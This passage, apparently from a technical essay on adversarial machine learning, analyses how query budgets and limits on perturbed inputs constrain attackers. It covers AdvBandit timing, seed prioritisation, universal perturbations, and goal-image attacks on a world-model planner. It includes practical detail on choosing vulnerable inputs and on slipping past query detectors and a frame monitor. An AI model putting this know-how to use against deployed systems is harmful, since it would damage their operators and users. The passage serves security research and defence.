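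The combined score is the lowest of the three weighted scores, so one very poor score is enough to rule out an attack. Telikani and Gandomi say that their weights emphasise damage while many attacks remain and concealment when few do. But a larger weight makes a score less likely to be the lowest, so it relaxes the requirement on that score.

AdvBandit and the rule of Lin and colleagues also treat the victim's confidence differently. Telikani and Gandomi argue that attacks succeed more often when the victim is undecided between options, whereas Lin and colleagues attack when the agent strongly prefers one action. An undecided victim's mistakes are likely to do less damage, so scoring success and damage separately lets the attacker look for moments that offer enough of both.

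This study compares the selection rule with random timing, which the driving study did not do. The table gives results for attacks on a bandit designed to resist them, using Yelp restaurant reviews. Regret is the total reward the victim lost compared with always choosing the best option.

| Rounds attacked | Victim's regret | Attack success rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 200 rounds | 289 | 25% | 27% |
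| Fixed threshold | 378 | 31% | 26% |
| Chance of success × damage only | 601 | 40% | 28% |
| Full selection rule, 197 rounds | 673 | 42% | 19% |
| Every round | 721 | 51% | 42% |

The full rule produced more than twice the regret of random timing and nearly as much as attacking every round. Leaving out concealment reduced regret by only about a tenth but raised the detection rate by half.

At most 197 of the 673 regret in the table can come directly from the attacked rounds, since there were 197 attacks and a wrong choice adds at most 1 to the regret. The rest comes from other rounds, through lasting damage to what the victim learned and through the ordinary mistakes of a system that is still learning. The 673 includes those ordinary mistakes, so the table can't show how much of it the attack caused.

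Other results in the paper don't fit well with these. For what appears to be the same test, the paper reports regrets of 673, 573 and 393 in different places. In the experiment that gives 393, doubling the budget to 400 attacks raised regret to 703, an increase of 79%. In the table above, going from 197 attacks to all 5,000 raised it by only 7%. The advantage over random timing is large enough to be credible, but the paper is weak evidence that 200 attacks achieve nearly as much as 5,000 would.

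Telikani and Gandomi also derive a lower bound on the victim's regret, equal to B times an average margin, minus smaller terms. For each attacked round, the margin is Δ − 2Lε, or zero if that is negative, where Δ is the difference in reward between the best option and the attacker's target, and L limits how fast the reward can change with the input. A perturbation of size ε can move each option's reward by at most Lε, so a positive margin means that the perturbation is too small to close the gap. Telikani and Gandomi interpret it the opposite way, as a sign that the perturbation is large enough. The bound also falls as ε grows, although a larger ε gives the attacker more freedom.

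AdvBandit sends the victim no test inputs, so a cap on outside queries would not stop it. But it needs to observe the victim's choices throughout the stream, including the 4,800 rounds it does not perturb, because the surrogate learns from those choices.

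## Whether needing fewer queries means perturbing fewer inputs

Attacks such as AdvBandit suggest that query efficiency and the perturbed-input limit are separate problems. The argument for this rests on three premises:

1. Query efficiency concerns the cost of finding a perturbation. A lower q makes each one cheaper to construct.
2. The perturbed-input limit concerns how many of the n inputs the attacker may alter, whatever each alteration cost to construct.
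3. Either limit can bind while the other is slack. An attacker can run out of queries before altering k inputs, or alter k inputs with queries to spare.

It follows that a lower q does not in itself let the attacker alter more inputs, or do the same damage with fewer. If Q is the query budget and every input needs its own perturbation, the number of inputs the attacker can alter is

m = min(k, Q/q)

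Consider an attacker who has a total of Q = 1,000 queries and can perturb at most k = 20 inputs. Reducing the number of queries needed per input, q, from 500 to 50 raises the number of inputs the attacker can perturb, m, from 2 to 20. Reducing q again to 5 would let the attacker prepare 200 inputs, but m would stay at 20 because of the limit k.

Published attacks show that either the query limit or the limit on altered inputs, k, can constrain an attacker on its own. A direct transfer attack makes no victim queries, so only k limits how many inputs it alters. Fan and colleagues' driving attacker trained for 12,000 steps, then altered about three observations per drive, though it was allowed five to ten. With only 1,000 victim queries, it could not have completed that training, however many observations it was allowed to alter.

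The formula relies on three assumptions, all of which can fail: the attacker tests perturbations somewhere other than the system under attack, all inputs are equally hard to attack, and each input needs its own perturbation. It also counts altered inputs without accounting for how much damage each one does.

### Trials on a live system

An attacker who has tampered with a camera may have no way to query the model except by feeding altered frames to the live system. Every trial is then a perturbed input and counts toward k whether or not it succeeds, so k also limits the number of queries.

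Suppose k = 20 and each success takes q trials, including the successful one. An attacker who needs a new perturbation for each input gets 20/q successes, rounded down. But the first perturbation that works might also work on later inputs, especially if they are near-identical frames from a fixed camera. After q − 1 failed trials, the attacker could use it on all 21 − q remaining inputs.

| Trials per success, q | Successes with a new perturbation for each input | Successes with one reusable perturbation |
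|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 11 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

Reducing q from 10 to 5 gives the attacker two more successes if each input needs its own perturbation, and five more if one perturbation can be reused. Reducing it from 500 to 50, as in the invented example of 10,000 images, adds no successes because both numbers exceed the limit of 20.

Many query-based attacks need more than 20 queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran Square Attack on CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. The attack averaged 63 queries against an ordinary classifier and 72 against one trained to resist attacks. Some newer attacks have a reasonable chance of succeeding within 20 queries. DPAttack did so on 39.5% of images in its own paper's test on ResNet-50.

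With good surrogates, the attacker might do better to send 20 different transferred images, at one trial each. Suya and colleagues measured targeted transfer rates of 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and 3.4% on ImageNet. At those rates, 20 trials would give, on average, about 13 successes on CIFAR-10 and fewer than one on ImageNet.

Monitoring can create such a limit even if nobody has set one. Eykholt and colleagues added three simple detectors that compare new images with the last 50 queries. Depending on the detector and the victim, they caught *Square Attack* in 66% to 92% of attempts, after an average of 17 to 34 queries. In the remaining attempts, the attack succeeded first. The detectors checked only one image from each round of about six queries, so checking every query might have caught the attack sooner.

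Attackers who choose their queries carefully can get past many detectors that compare the inputs themselves. *Mind the Gap* (2025) therefore looks at how the attacker updates the image from one query to the next.

A limit may also count only some trials, as in the moderation example of Salmani and colleagues, where only blocked posts are violations. If a share c of failed trials counts towards k, each success uses up 1 + c(q − 1) of the limit, and the number of successes is

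k / [1 + c(q − 1)]

This equals k when no failed trials count and k/q when they all do. With k = 20 and q = 50, if one failed trial in ten counts, the number of successes falls from 20 to about 3.

In practice, attackers have often found ways to test freely. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four documented cases. In one, the email security company Proofpoint put its model's scores in email headers, so researchers could send many emails and train a surrogate on the scores. The live service did not cap these trials, so they did not use up any limit on altered inputs. In another, two fraudsters fooled a Chinese face-recognition system by feeding it fake images through a modified phone, and the app apparently let them try as often as they liked.

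### Choosing the easiest inputs

Some images take far fewer queries to attack than others, so an attacker who can choose which images to alter may save queries just by picking the easier ones.

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, the attacker tries transferred images first, then starts a query attack from each image that fails to transfer. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, this cut the average number of victim queries per adversarial example from 1,203 to 276 for one query attack, AutoZOOM.

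The number of queries needed varied widely among the images that failed to transfer. With NES, another query attack, the tenth of these CIFAR-10 images that needed the fewest queries averaged 51, compared with 933 for the whole group. Seed prioritisation is meant to identify such images, or "seeds", in advance. Its first phase ranks the original images using surrogates, as described earlier, and makes one victim query per image. If this yields too few adversarial examples, the second phase ranks the failures by the scores the victim returned. In an untargeted attack, it starts with the images on which the correct class had the smallest lead.

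The table shows total queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist attacks, with a pool of 1,000 images. "Random order" means running the full hybrid attack on one randomly chosen image after another.

| Adversarial examples wanted | Random order | Seed prioritisation | Best order in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24,054 | 20.4 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 49,372 | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 125,327 | 218.2 | 50.0 |
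| 100 | 251,917 | 826.2 | 107.8 |

An attacker with k = 20 saves more than 49,000 queries this way but still alters 20 images at deployment. But on a live system, the same ranking also produces more successes per perturbed input. Twenty trials in ranked order would produce about ten successes, whereas 20 transferred images in random order would produce about two.

Once no direct transfers remain, the victim's scores are a better guide than the surrogates to which images to attack next. Suya and colleagues needed 1,248 queries to find ten more adversarial examples when they ranked the remaining images by the victim's scores, 3,465 when they ranked them by PGD steps on the surrogates, and 26,336 when they attacked them in random order. These totals appear to include the 1,000 queries of the first phase.

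Ranking can also waste queries. In a targeted attack on ImageNet without surrogates, ranking 100 unaltered images by the victim's scores raised the number of queries needed for the first success from 22,178 to 32,490, although it lowered the total for larger numbers of successes. Suya and colleagues suspect that the victim's scores on natural images poorly predict how hard those images are to attack. With surrogates and both phases of ranking, the first success took 28 queries.

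All of these savings require that the attacker can choose which inputs to perturb. An attacker who has to alter one particular person's photograph can't replace it with an easier one.

### Predicting which images are vulnerable

Some rankings need no victim queries at all. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, propose a score that doesn't require a surrogate of the victim either. A separate network marks the part of the image that contains the main object, and a standard edge filter measures how sharply the values change at each point. The score, called object texture intensity, is

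OTI = (1/N) Σ |texture at i|, summed over the points i that belong to the object

where N is the number of values in the whole image. A low score means that the object is small or has little texture. Such an image gives the victim less evidence for the correct class, so it probably lies closer to the decision boundary.

Liang and colleagues ranked 50,000 ImageNet images and attacked the 10% with the lowest scores. Across six transfer attacks at ε = 10/255, the average attack success rate was 13.39% higher than with random selection. They probably mean percentage points, in which case an attacker with k = 20 would gain between two and three successes. The improvement was 12.24% against models trained to resist attacks and 6.79% for targeted attacks.

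Part of this improvement may not come from the attacks. The paper's success measure counts every altered image that the victim model mislabels, including any it would have mislabelled anyway. Liang and colleagues say that small objects and weak textures make images difficult to classify, so the selected images probably include more that the model would mislabel without any alteration.

They also tested two label-only attacks, ADBA and TtBA, and found that images with low scores needed smaller perturbations. This suggests that an attacker would reach a fixed ε with fewer queries on those images, but they did not count queries.

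Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, use the gradient of the loss instead. They measure the zero-gradient percentage, the share of an input's values at which the gradient is zero after clipping. Changing those values slightly has little effect on the loss, so an input with few of them gives the attacker more values that are useful to change. Inputs with the lowest percentages were on average 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly selected ones. The measure carried over between model architectures, so an attacker can compute it on a surrogate model.

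Karunanayake and colleagues report that filtering inputs in this way before an attack improved on a conventional query-based attack by an average of 30.4% and on a conventional surrogate attack by 44.9%. Success rates rose, especially for small perturbations, but they do not measure how many queries the filter saved.

The same prediction can help both an attacker with few queries and one who may alter only a few inputs, as long as every success does equal damage. If damage varies, the two attackers may want different inputs. The table below gives an invented example with five images, all of which the attacker can eventually make the victim mislabel.

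| Image | Damage if mislabelled | Victim queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 400 |
| B | 6 | 300 |
| C | 4 | 50 |
| D | 3 | 30 |
| E | 2 | 20 |

An attacker with 1,000 queries who may alter two images should choose A and B, for a total damage of 16. With 100 queries and permission to alter all five, the attacker should choose C, D and E, for a total of 9. Ranking inputs by damage, as VIRTUAL+ tries to do, is right when k is the only limit, but ranking them by damage per query usually works better when the query budget is the only limit.

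### One perturbation for many inputs

An attacker can search once for a universal perturbation and apply it to any number of inputs. Each use still alters one more input, so the saved queries don't raise the limit k. When k is small, finding a universal perturbation can even take more queries than searching separately for each input.

Suppose a universal perturbation takes 2,000 queries to the victim model to construct and works on 60% of images, while a perturbation made for a single image takes 50 queries and works 90% of the time.

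| Images altered, k | Separate perturbations | One universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 queries, 18 successes | 2,000 queries, 12 successes |
| 1,000 | 50,000 queries, 900 successes | 2,000 queries, 600 successes |

With these figures, the universal perturbation saves queries only if the attacker alters more than 40 images. An attacker with k = 20 does better on both counts by attacking each image separately.

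Fan and colleagues describe an earlier attack on reinforcement-learning agents that used a database of ready-made universal perturbations to induce the actions the attacker wanted. The attacker looks up a perturbation instead of searching for one at each step, but must still alter the observation. Fan and colleagues considered such perturbations hard to design for driving, where actions are continuous and observations are complex.

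The share of k that a universal perturbation uses also depends on what k counts. Placing a sticker on a camera lens is one physical action, but it alters every frame. The sticker would use up a limit of 20 frames in less than a second of ordinary video, but a limit on physical tampering might count it once.

### One goal image or every replanning frame

A single altered input can do lasting damage if the system keeps using it. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, attacked LeWorldModel, which plans actions in simulated control tasks from a current camera image and an image of the goal. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each image into a list of 192 numbers. The planner predicts where different sequences of actions would lead and looks for the sequence that minimises

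C = ‖ẑ − z_g‖²

where ẑ is the predicted list at the end of the sequence and z_g is the list for the goal image. The planner encodes a new camera image each time it replans, but the goal image stays the same.

In the Push-T task, an agent must push a T-shaped block into a given position. The attacker renders a false scene with the block about 17 pixels from its real position, then uses PGD to alter the real image until the encoder gives it almost the same list of numbers as the false scene. The attacker needs a copy of the encoder, which is public, but no access to the planner. In Two-Room, the attack misrepresents the agent's position instead.

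The table shows the share of episodes in which the planner completed the task when the attacker altered either the goal image once or every camera frame used for replanning.

| Task | ε | No attack | Goal image altered | Every replanning frame altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 4/255 | 87.0% | 32.3% | 35.3% |
| Push-T | 8/255 | 87.0% | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| Two-Room | 4/255 | 86.0% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
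| Two-Room | 8/255 | 86.0% | 30.0% | 48.0% |

Altering the goal image did at least as much damage as altering every replanning frame, because a false goal misdirects every plan. Random noise at ε = 8/255 had almost no effect. Bhosikar and colleagues don't state how many frames the camera attack altered per episode, so it's unclear how many fewer inputs the goal attack altered. The difference may be small. A plan seems to cover up to 25 steps and an episode lasts at most 50, so an episode could have as few as two replanning frames.

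The goal attack alters fewer images than the camera attack because it targets an influential input. Each altered image took 121 forward and backward passes through the attacker's own copy of the encoder. In a separate test on Push-T scenes at ε = 4/255, cutting this to 26 passes lowered the share of scenes in which the encoder misplaced the block from 73% to 70%. With fewer passes per image, the goal attack would still alter one image and the camera attack would still alter every replanning frame.

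Altering fewer inputs sometimes made the attack easier to detect. LeWorldModel has a monitor that compares each new camera image with the model's prediction. At ε = 4/255, the monitor flagged every clip with a single altered frame, because the block seemed to jump. When the attacker altered all the frames consistently, it flagged only 57% of clips, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The monitor never checks the goal image, so it misses attacks on that image entirely.

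The goal image also has less influence in some tasks. In a cube-moving task, the attack at ε = 4/255 reduced success only from 70.0% to 53.6%. In 73.2% of those episodes, the cube was already close enough to the goal at the start.

### When the limits are separate, linked or identical

The limits on queries and perturbed inputs are separate if trials don't count towards k, the query budget is already enough for k inputs, and the attacker gains nothing by preparing extra candidates. An attacker might meet these conditions if they control 20 fixed images, can test on a copy of the model, and have an attack that almost always works. Lowering q then saves time or money but doesn't change the damage.

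The two are linked if saved queries let the attacker alter more inputs or choose better ones. If the query budget covers fewer than k inputs, lowering q lets the attacker alter more, up to k. Beyond that point, spare queries can still help the attacker choose which inputs to alter. Suppose that transferred images work 55% of the time and k is 20. Sending 20 untested images gives 11 successes on average. Testing about 36 candidates elsewhere first, at one query each, would on average find 20 that work, so those 36 queries add nine successes. The link also runs the other way, because freedom to choose inputs can lower q, and a large k spreads the queries used to find a universal perturbation over more inputs.

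The limit on queries and the limit on perturbed inputs are the same if every query is a perturbed input that counts towards k and the attacker can learn about the victim only through queries. They differ somewhat if the attacker has a surrogate, because the attacker can then run part of the search on the surrogate instead of the live system.

They are also identical if the query budget is the only thing that limits the number of inputs. For example, if each image takes 500 queries and the budget is 10,000 queries, an attacker can alter only 20 of 10,000 images. Reducing q to 50 then raises k from 20 to 200.
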